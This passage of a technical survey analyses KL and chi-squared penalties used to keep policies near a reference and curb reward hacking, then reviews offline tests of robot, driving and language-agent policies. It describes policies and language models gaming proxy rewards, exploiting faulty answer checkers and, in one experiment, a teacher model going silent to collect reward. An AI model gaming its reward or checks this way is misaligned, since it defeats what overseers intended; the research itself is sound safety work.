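Here *J̃* is the return under the flawed reward (the proxy reward), *D* measures divergence from the reference policy, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Jacob and colleagues used a formula of this kind to keep a Diplomacy player human-like. Using it as a safeguard means hoping that similar actions have similar consequences.

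### Divergence per step and per run

*D* is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In a single state *s*, it is

$$\text{KL}_s=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

and its unit is the nat. If the candidate always takes an action that the reference takes with probability *q*, the divergence is ln(1/*q*). It is infinite if the reference never takes that action.

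The same formula applies to whole runs, with the probability of a run in place of the probability of an action. That probability is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of the world's responses. Both policies act in the same world, so the responses cancel in the ratio, and the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum:

$$\text{KL}_{\text{run}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi}\left[\text{KL}_{s_t}\right]$$

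The trajectory divergence is therefore the sum of the per-step divergences over the states the candidate visits. Most agreement scores instead use the states the reference visits. For language models, each step adds a token (a word or part of one). *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that developers commonly estimate the trajectory divergence from token-level terms.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) explains that a penalty on total divergence from the reference policy counts the divergence of all later tokens against each token, while a token-level penalty counts only the token's own. The token-level version therefore does not discourage a step that leads to larger divergence later.

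### What a small trajectory divergence guarantees

If the return always lies between 0 and *R*, Pinsker's inequality gives

$$\left|J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})\right|\le R\,\sqrt{\frac{\text{KL}_{\text{run}}}{2}}$$

The inequality limits how much the probability of any event can differ between the two policies, and their returns can differ by at most *R* times that limit. At 0.02 nats, the returns differ by at most 10% of *R*, so the candidate can't be much worse than the reference, or much better. At 2 nats or more, the bound allows any return.

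For rare accidents, a direct calculation gives a tighter limit. If the reference crashes in one run in 10,000 and the trajectory divergence is 0.1 nats, the candidate crashes in at most about 2.3% of runs, which is still more than 200 times the reference's rate. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which analyzes language models that exploit faulty answer checkers, likewise concludes that a KL limit keeps the exploit rare only if it is rare under the reference.

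### One departure in 1,000 steps

A small average per step gives no such guarantee. Suppose a program makes 1,000 decisions about a company's payments. At one of them, the reference policy has a 1% chance of paying a large invoice without checking it, and the candidate always pays. At every other step, the two policies are identical. The trajectory divergence is

$$1\times\ln\frac{1}{0.01}=\ln 100\approx 4.6\text{ nats}$$

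and the average is only 0.0046 nats per step. If the invoice is fraudulent and large enough to bankrupt the company, the company survives 99% of the time under the reference and never under the candidate.

Another candidate with the same average could be harmless. Suppose each payment can be filed in two equally good ways, and the reference chooses each half the time. A candidate that chooses one of them 54.8% of the time also diverges by 0.0046 nats per step. Both candidates also have the same total, so it can't identify the dangerous one, but at 4.6 nats it does show that Pinsker's inequality offers no protection.

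With an average of *k* nats per step, the bound is *R*√(*Tk*/2), which grows with the length of the task. In a run of 10,000 steps, an average of 0.0046 nats per step allows ten departures like the unchecked payment. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) therefore advise language model developers to consider total divergence instead of divergence per token.

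### Constraining actions or states

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalizing a policy for differing from the reference in its actions with penalizing it for differing in how often it reaches each state and takes each action there. One of their simulations, in which a policy doses insulin for a diabetes patient, shows why the two can differ. The proxy reward prioritizes the cost of the insulin. A policy that tends to give slightly less insulin than the reference stays close to it in its actions, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range.

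In another simulation, the policy sets lockdown rules during a pandemic, and the proxy leaves out the political damage they cause. In a third, a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler that makes all the plants look watered. The table shows the median true return over five training runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose returns are in thousands.

| Simulation | Reference policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
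|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than the reference. Penalising differences from the reference's actions prevented this, but didn't improve on the reference in the blood glucose or pandemic simulations. Penalising differences in both states and actions improved on it in all four simulations. Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty weight that gave the best true return in each case. A developer who can't measure the true return couldn't choose the weight this way.

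Both penalties in the table use the chi-squared divergence. If μ(*s*, *a*) is how often a policy reaches state *s* and takes action *a*, it is

$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}-1\right]$$

KL averages the logarithm of this ratio, so it penalises rare behaviour much less than chi-squared divergence does. At the step with the unchecked invoice, the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' actions is 99, while KL is 4.6.

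The theory assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of *r* on the states and actions of the reference policy. They may differ by any amount elsewhere. If Δ is the candidate's improvement over the reference, in standard deviations of each reward under the reference, then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\ge\frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

With *r* = 0.8, a proxy improvement of 0.9 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true return improves by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. At a divergence of 4, the bound falls to −0.375, so the true return could get worse. The bound also requires that the candidate do only things the reference sometimes does. Laidlaw and colleagues show that even when this requirement is met, the bound can stay at or below zero although a better policy exists.

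They also prove that no penalty on the average divergence between actions can give such a guarantee for every task. Their proof uses a candidate that leaves a good state twice as often as the reference. Suppose the reference has a 0.1% chance of leaving at each step, the candidate 0.2%, and neither can return. After 1,000 steps, the reference is still in the good state in 37% of runs and the candidate in 14%. The average divergence is only 0.00017 nats per step, or 0.17 nats in total. For that total, Pinsker's inequality allows a difference of up to 29 percentage points, so the actual difference of 23 points is consistent with it.

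A small trajectory divergence keeps the visited states close to the reference policy's, but requiring one can be stricter than necessary. For example, a machine might have two buttons that do the same thing. If the reference presses each button half the time and the candidate always presses the left one, each press adds 0.69 nats to the divergence. After 100 presses, the divergence is 69 nats, even though the machine has gone through the same states under both policies.

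When a language model generates text, the action-level total equals the state-level KL because only one sequence of tokens leads to each state. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared only chi-squared and KL in this setting. The median true reward was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy, but one of the five KL runs ended in reward hacking.

### Retests of the state-level penalty

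To estimate how often each policy reaches each state, Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' runs apart. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that the original method trained this network too little. The policy still reached states that the reference never visits, where the guarantee doesn't apply. Training the network longer made this much rarer.

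Liu and colleagues also propose training against the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation *r* with the proxy. Their policies had better worst-case returns than those trained with the original method, as expected from training for the worst case. The policies were also competitive on the true reward, which is a weaker result but a test more independent of the training objective. Liu and colleagues note that there is no principled way to choose *r*, and they selected it by trying several values.

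*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a search for a penalty weight that would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe reference policy and a reward-hacking policy. With a KL penalty over states and actions, no weight did so in any of ten training runs on two of the four simple tasks. One of the two was tomato watering, where Laidlaw and colleagues had succeeded. Their reference policy was trained on the true reward but took a random action 10% of the time, so a better policy was close by, which may explain the different results.

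### When the reference is an imitation

Developers of language models have no exact description of how the people they trust behave, so they train a model to imitate human writing and penalise a new policy when it diverges from that model. Cohen and colleagues point out that a policy can be close to the imitation without being close to the people it imitates.

Suppose a clerk never pays an unchecked invoice, but the imitation pays one with probability 1% because its training data included too few invoices to rule this out. KL(clerk ‖ imitation) is then only 0.01 nats. For a candidate that always pays, KL(candidate ‖ imitation) is 4.6 nats, while KL(candidate ‖ clerk) is infinite.

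Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computer program as an explanation of the demonstrations and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. For every program that fits the demonstrations, there is another that acts identically until some event that has never happened before, and then maximises the reward. The demonstrations can't rule out this second program. If its extra instructions take 30 bits, the imitator has to give such programs at least about a billionth of its total weight. After such an event, a candidate can therefore switch to maximising the reward while adding at most about 21 nats in total to its divergence from the imitator, however long the run continues. More demonstrations help only by making simple new events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

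Real language models aren't imitators of this kind, so Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment with one, Mixtral. The candidate played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The network's design enforced a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The first silences used up much of the budget, but after that the model itself predicted more silence, so continuing used very little more of it.

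With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. That budget still allows a candidate to always do something that the original model does in one run out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who behaves like this. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, although the average divergence per token was lower. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's conversations better than the trained teacher's in 85% of comparisons at 10 nats and 89% at 20.

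The experiment supports part of the argument. It shows that a candidate can make an imitation switch to a simple, unusual pattern for a one-off penalty, but it doesn't test whether reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple enough to keep that penalty small.

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation assigns to it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. With high probability, a candidate diverges from this imitator at least as much as from the trusted person, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the person. This resembles Goel and colleagues' method, which stops a run when plausible policies disagree. Nobody yet knows how to compute the imitator efficiently. A group of separately trained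 models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend that where mistakes could be catastrophic.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

The bound from Pinsker's inequality applies only when the return is bounded, but a proxy reward may have no upper limit. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy as the true reward plus an error. They prove that if the proxy is heavy-tailed under the reference, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

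Suppose the proxy exceeds *x* in a share 1/*x*³ of the reference's runs. If a candidate raises the share of runs above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand, the average rises by more than 1 point, with a KL divergence from the reference of about 0.013 nats. Raising the share of runs above a million to one in a million also adds more than 1 point, with a divergence of only 0.00003 nats. If the share fell as e^(−*x*) instead, each change would produce a divergence of about 1 nat.

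Such a candidate isn't necessarily harmful, because it differs from the reference in so few runs that a bounded true return hardly changes. But it is no better than the reference, despite its enormous proxy reward. Chi-squared divergence penalizes this kind of change heavily, with a value of about 1,000 for the first change in the example. Using KL between states would not help, according to Kwa and colleagues.

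Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite when the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. In that case, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. They tested two reward models for language models and found mostly light tails. They also searched for inputs with extreme rewards, and using the best one in 1% of responses would add 13 nats of KL divergence for a gain of about 0.02 points.

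Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Earlier experiments had found that too much training on a reward model lowers the true reward, which shouldn't happen with light-tailed, independent errors. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on the true reward. Capping the proxy reward removes the heavy tail, but it can create a new error. For example, a stock-trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

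### What the constraint prevents and what it costs

The best evidence for the constraint is that penalised policies did better than unpenalised ones in Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations. In traffic, even the action penalty reduced the loss from 57,000 to 1,300. But these results come from particular tasks and do not follow from Pinsker's inequality. The inequality guarantees a change in return within 10% only if the total KL divergence is at most 0.02 nats, or 0.00002 per step over 1,000 steps. The budgets in Cohen and colleagues' experiment were 500 to 1,000 times as large.

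Within its budget, a policy still follows the proxy. For the KL penalty, the best policy produces an output *x* with probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\left(\tilde R(x)/\lambda\right)$$

where *R̃* is the proxy reward. *GARDO* (2025) draws the consequence that only the proxy decides between two outputs that are equally likely under the reference. With λ = 1, if the worse output has a proxy reward 3 points higher, the policy produces it 20 times as often as the better one.

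Tightly constraining a policy to its reference also prevents improvement. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this limits performance when the reference is poor, while a loose constraint lets the policy exploit errors in the reward. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training had already made a model exploit its answer checker less than the reference would. A strong KL penalty undid this improvement, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

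The path a policy takes during training may matter as well as how far it diverges from the reference. Some developers periodically reset the reference to the current policy, which in theory has the same effect as weakening the penalty on divergence. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) found that resets led to a much higher true reward than training without them, and attributed this to the path that training takes.

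Trajectory KL is easy to measure if both policies give probabilities for their actions, as language models do. The developer runs the candidate and adds up the logarithms of the ratios between the candidate's action probabilities and the reference's. With a deterministic reference, such as the hotel-pricing rule, any departure makes the KL infinite, so the developer would first have to add randomness to the reference. How much to add is a judgement about risk, because it determines how heavily unusual actions count. If the rule takes an unusual action 1% of the time, a candidate that always takes it adds 4.6 nats to the KL each time, and if the rule takes it 0.01% of the time, the candidate adds 9.2.

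A state-level penalty is harder to compute. Laidlaw and colleagues' method needs new runs from both policies in every round of training, plus the second network, whose estimates are least reliable for rare states. This is practical in a fast simulator. For ordinary text generation, the trajectory total already gives the state-level KL, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ for language-model agents that use tools or hold long conversations. Both versions need runs of the candidate, so for use in a hospital or on a road, a developer would have to apply them in a simulator first.

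## Tests that predict closed-loop performance better

Several tests predict closed-loop performance better than agreement scores do, but each takes more work than reading a recording and still leaves something out.

| Test | Gap it closes | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the candidate's own states | States only the candidate reaches | Runs of the candidate, and a reference that can answer in those states | Size and sign of each disagreement; a reference that is unreliable there |
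| Targeted probes | Known situations that recordings lack | Setting up each situation | Failures nobody anticipated |
| Physics simulator | Effects of the candidate's actions on the rest of the run | Building scenes and matching the real controller | Differences from reality, which affect some policies more than others |
| Learned world model | The same, without hand-built scenes | Robot recordings, ideally including failures, and computing time | Imagined successes; errors by automatic judges |
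| Map of similar agents | The unknown relation between agreement and success | Measured results for many other agents | Unfamiliar environments; models that don't reveal probabilities |

Critical Interval MSE, NAVSIM's score and the offline estimators need no new runs, but they still depend on which situations the recordings contain.

### Agreement on the candidate's own states

DAgger's method of collecting labels can also be used to test a finished candidate. A human reference has to either label the states the candidate reached after the run is over or take over during the run. If the reference is a program in a simulator, the developer can query it at every step without giving it control.

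In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) did this with SimLingo, a camera-based driving model, in the CARLA simulator. Their reference was PDM-Lite, a planner that gets the positions of other vehicles directly from the simulator and succeeds on 92% of Bench2Drive's routes. They collected the states just before SimLingo's collisions, ran PDM-Lite on each to get a plan, and predicted where the plan would lead. Of PDM-Lite's plans from the last 20 frames before a collision, 45% still ended in a predicted crash, compared with 28% over the last 40 frames.

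In those states, a candidate could agree perfectly with the reference and still crash. Disagreeing there may also lose nothing, because the advantage of the candidate's action depends on what the reference would achieve from the same state.

PDM-Lite responds to most predicted collisions by braking along its planned route, without checking whether braking is enough. When Zhong and colleagues let the planner move sideways and choose other speeds, the two figures fell to 31% and 19%. Some of the remaining crashes were probably already unavoidable, since the improved planner found a collision-free plan in 95% of states about two seconds before the collision, but in only 58% of those in the last 0.4 seconds. These predictions are approximate because they assume other vehicles don't react.

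Disagreement was also a poor warning of danger. An alarm based on how much SimLingo's steering differed from the planner's went off in 618 of 699 stretches of driving that ended without a collision. In stretches that ended in a collision, only 14% of first alarms came in the last two seconds, and nearly all the others came earlier. Zhong and colleagues did better by checking whether braking would still prevent a collision and whether another manoeuvre could. With this check, 82% of first alarms came in the last two seconds, although it missed 56 of 276 collisions.

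The reference may also act on information the candidate doesn't have. SimLingo has only a front camera, so it can't match a planner that reacts to a vehicle behind it. Restricting the reference to what the camera captures gives a fairer measure of how well the candidate uses its inputs. The unrestricted reference is still useful for finding crashes that only another sensor could prevent.

If no reference is available, a substitute based on the stopping rule of Goel and colleagues is to count how often the candidate's runs reach a state where other policies trained on the same demonstrations would act differently. In their theory, sets of at most 20 such policies are enough to keep the expected share of late stops at 5% on the expert's recordings from the new environment. Nobody has shown that this count predicts success on a robot. Policies trained on the same data can also share a fault,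 such as keeping the arm still, and the count would miss it because they would all agree.

### Probes for situations that recordings lack

A targeted probe puts the candidate in a chosen situation and checks one thing. Gao and colleagues, for example, pushed a car off its line near junctions. This kind of probe can expose a policy that never recovers, but it doesn't necessarily rank policies by normal performance, since training on pushes didn't improve ordinary turns in Gao and colleagues' policy.

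Wang and colleagues' RoboEval benchmark for robot arms starts simulated tasks with objects shifted, rotated or both. It also records how far each policy gets, which helps when nearly every run fails. Three of the five policies never lifted a tray, but they completed 35 to 48% of the task's stages.

In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built SIMPLER, a set of simulated versions of two common robot-arm setups. They varied the lighting, background, table, camera position and surrounding objects, and compared the effects with those in real trials. New patterned table textures lowered success by 24% in simulation and 25% on the real robot, while new solid colours lowered it by 2% and 4%. One policy, Octo-Base, was unusually sensitive to the colour of the simulated arm. When they wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance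 again dropped more than another policy's.

The test that would have helped most in Cowling's study, one for detecting policies that never start moving the arm, is still only a proposal. Cowling suggests showing each policy the opening frames of held-out demonstrations, while the arm is at rest, and checking whether the predicted actions would move it within a second. The operator also waits on most of those frames, so the useful figure is probably the share of frames on which the policy would move the arm.

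Cowling could test the probe without new robot trials by comparing its result for each existing checkpoint with how often that checkpoint started. Even a successful probe would miss failures caused by dimmer light on the robot unless someone recorded new opening frames in that light.

### Physics simulators for robot arms

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER mainly to rank policies trained on real data. They replayed recorded actions in the simulator and adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until it followed the real arm's path. When they copied the real robot's settings directly, the simulated arm missed a can that the real one had picked up. They also put photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and matched the colours of the objects and the arm.

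"Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation" compared six checkpoints on three tasks. Pearson's *r*, which measures how closely two sets of results follow a straight line, averaged 0.92 between success in the paper's simulator, SIMPLER, and success on the real robot. For squared action error on validation recordings, the average was 0.31. The mean maximum rank violation (lower is better), which the paper introduced, was 5.6 percentage points for SIMPLER and 37.5 for the action error.

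Partial realism didn't always help. In a smaller test with three policies, matching the background and a drawer but not the arm raised the rank violation from 8.7 to 14.2 points. Matching all three lowered it to 5.0.

The remaining differences from reality can also affect one policy much more than another. *AutoEval* (2025) reports that the policy Open-π<sub>0</sub> did very badly in SIMPLER at putting an eggplant in a sink but often succeeded on the real robot. A developer who used SIMPLER to shortlist policies for this task could have rejected a good one. AutoEval instead automates trials on real robots, which saves more than 99% of the human evaluators' time but still takes up robot time. *PolaRiS* (2025) keeps the simulator but reconstructs its scenes from real ones. Across six pairs of real and simulated environments, its results correlated more strongly with real performance than earlier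 simulated tests did.

### Learned world models

Since 2025, many researchers have replaced the physics simulator with a learned world model, a network that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's actions. The policy chooses its next actions from the predicted images, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. A person or another AI model then judges whether the video shows a success. This method appeals to researchers because real trials take a lot of human work. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 2,500 real trials took 100 hours of it.

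*WorldEval* (2025), an early example trained on 1,400 real robot runs, found a strong correlation with real performance. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports an *r* of 0.88 across policies with different designs and training data, with 20 real trials per policy. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found strong correlations for four kinds of policy, though they scored slightly higher in the world model than in reality. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), adding supervision about the scene's physical state raised the average *r* from 0.60 to 0.89.

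*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the highest correlation with real trials, an *r* of 0.98 across six policies tested in 90 sessions each. But its world model received the first image and the policy's whole sequence of actions, so the policy never reacted to a predicted image. The result shows that the model can predict the outcome of given actions. To replace a real trial, it would also have to produce images realistic enough for the policy to choose the right actions.

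World models often make tasks look easier than they are. Many learn mainly from successful demonstrations, so when a gripper misses an object, the predicted video may still show the gripper holding it. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that such false completions were most common for policies that rarely succeed, and reduced the average error in predicted success from 12.9 to 7.1 points. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports the same bias in two other world models. Overrating every policy equally would not change the ranking, but overrating weak policies most narrows the gaps between scores, so chance can more easily reverse the policies' order.

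*PrimeSim* (2026) tested eight policies from the same 300 starting positions in a world model and in the LIBERO simulator, and the two rankings were identical. But world models can also underrate policies. A second one, fine-tuned for comparison, underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points. Like *DreamTrue* and *GroundedDream*, *PrimeSim* used a simulator as the standard of comparison, so its results don't show how well the rankings would hold on a real robot.

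Realistic images are a poor sign of a reliable world model. Ma and colleagues compared seven models using 324,000 short predicted segments, with 20 to 30 in each complete run, and found that following the robot's actions faithfully over a long run mattered more than the quality of individual frames. World models have particular trouble with contact. In *RoboWorld* (2026), scenes usually stayed stable until the robot touched an object, which could then fall apart or change shape. The AI model that judged the videos also made mistakes.

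### Agent Behavior Maps

For language-model agents, a developer may be able to predict success without running the new agent at all, given results for enough others. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, tried this with 100 open-weight models. They used 500 recorded runs in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At each of the 10,388 recorded steps, they calculated the logarithm of the probability that a model would take the recorded action. If ℓ<sub>*i*,*s*</sub> is this value for model *i* at step *s*, the model's coordinates are

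$$z_{i,s}=\frac{\ell_{i,s}-\bar\ell_i}{\sqrt{M}}$$

where ℓ̄<sub>*i*</sub> is the model's average and *M* is the number of steps. Suppose one model's values at three steps are −0.2, −0.4 and −3.0, and another's are −1.2, −1.4 and −4.0. The second model finds every recorded action less likely, but both have the same coordinates, because both find the third action unusually unlikely. The simplest predictor then averages the measured success rates of the nearest models.

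The table shows Pearson's *r* between predicted and actual success, with each model's success predicted from the other 99 models. The predictions in the last column come from a regression on both the coordinates and model size.

| Environment | Model size | Average log probability | Nearest models | Coordinates and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| TextWorld (text games) | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
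| BFCL (calling software functions) | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| MiniWoB++ (simple web pages) | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.63 |

The average log probability is log loss with the opposite sign, so it is an ordinary agreement score. It was the weakest predictor in every row. The pattern of agreement across situations was much more informative, at least in ALFWorld, where the typical error was 9 points. Part of that error is due to chance, since each success rate comes from only 50 tasks. On MiniWoB++, the nearest-model method had a slightly larger typical error than predicting the average success rate for every model.

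Fujikawa and colleagues also ran the models to see whether neighbours on the map behaved alike. They compared behaviour using simple distances between action sequences, such as the number of edits needed to turn one into another. The next table shows, in standard deviations, how much closer a model's behaviour in ALFWorld was to that of its five neighbours than to that of the remaining models. Each column uses a different method of choosing the neighbours.

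| Behaviour compared | Map | Same family | Similar size | Similar success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of action types | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Whole sequence (edit distance) | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Pairs of consecutive actions | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| First action | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The map was therefore better than success rates at finding models that act alike. The effect on edit distance was still 0.60 when neighbours had to come from other model families. In the other three environments, map neighbours behaved about as similarly as models with similar success rates did.

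The first action is the easiest of these to collect but one of the less repeatable. Distances calculated from one half of the ALFWorld tasks correlated with those from the other half at 0.78 for the first action, 0.91 for edit distance and 0.97 for the mix of action types.

The method requires the probability of a given action, which many commercial models don't reveal. Also, each model's success was predicted from the other 99 models, which usually included its relatives. Leaving out whole families would show whether the map can predict the success of a new kind of model.

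### Validating a proxy

All these tests are themselves proxies, and a developer has to compare them with closed-loop results before relying on them. Those results can be too noisy for the purpose. Suppose policy A succeeds in 60% of its trials and policy B in 80%:

| Trials per policy | 95% interval for A | 95% interval for B | Chance of a gap this large if they are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
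| 10 | 31–83% | 49–94% | 63% |
| 100 | 50–69% | 71–87% | 0.3% |

Ten trials each are too few to tell the two policies apart. Even if the true success rates are 60% for A and 80% for B, A will come out ahead 11% of the time and tie another 12%. With 100 trials each, A ties or beats B in only about one in 1,000 comparisons. Detecting a smaller gap, such as 75% versus 80%, four times out of five would take about 1,100 trials per policy.

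The same noise can make a good proxy look bad. Suppose the true success rates of a group of policies have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Running ten trials per policy adds a random error of about 15 points, so even a perfect proxy would have a correlation of only about 0.55 with the measured results. With 100 trials per policy, the correlation would be about 0.90. Starting every policy from the same positions also helps, because no policy benefits from easier starts.

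Rank correlations are also imprecise when they are computed from few policies. A correlation of 0.8 has an approximate 95% interval from 0.2 to 0.96 with eight policies, and from 0.6 to 0.9 with thirty. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compares only three policies, with five real runs of each per task, which is too few to establish how well its world model ranks them.

A proxy should also be tested on both closely related policies and policies of different kinds. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) ranks five checkpoints from one training run, and the extra data used to adapt its world model came from the same five checkpoints. That is a reasonable test for someone choosing when to stop training, but it can't show how the world model would rank a policy with a new design, such as Open-π<sub>0</sub>, which SIMPLER misjudged.

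A developer should also check whether a common cause, such as the amount of data or model size, explains the correlation. Fujikawa and colleagues compared their map with model size alone. Cowling subtracted the average error and average success for each number of demonstrations, then recalculated the correlation from the residuals.

Correlations should be reported with the selection regret. The comparison model in *PrimeSim* had a rank correlation of 0.90, but it ranked the best policy last among the top three. It predicted success rates of 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7% for policies that actually succeeded in 79%, 82% and 85% of trials. A developer who chose the policy with the highest predicted rate would lose only 3 percentage points, much less than in some cases where policies were chosen by plain action error.

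Finally, the developer has to repeat the validation after training or selecting policies on the proxy, because that is when NAVSIM's score and the hotel study's price-mix distances stopped being reliable. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends checking whether a policy can exploit a world model's errors, such as impossible contacts or tasks that end too early. A world model with exploitable errors may still rank existing policies well but be unsafe for training new ones.

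*HaWMPO* (2026) trained policies inside a fixed world model and gave less weight to runs that looked hallucinated. Average success in the LIBERO simulator rose from 48.7% to 63.7%, compared with 56.8% for an earlier method of training in a world model. Training on an imperfect proxy can therefore improve a policy, but measuring the improvement requires trials outside the world model.
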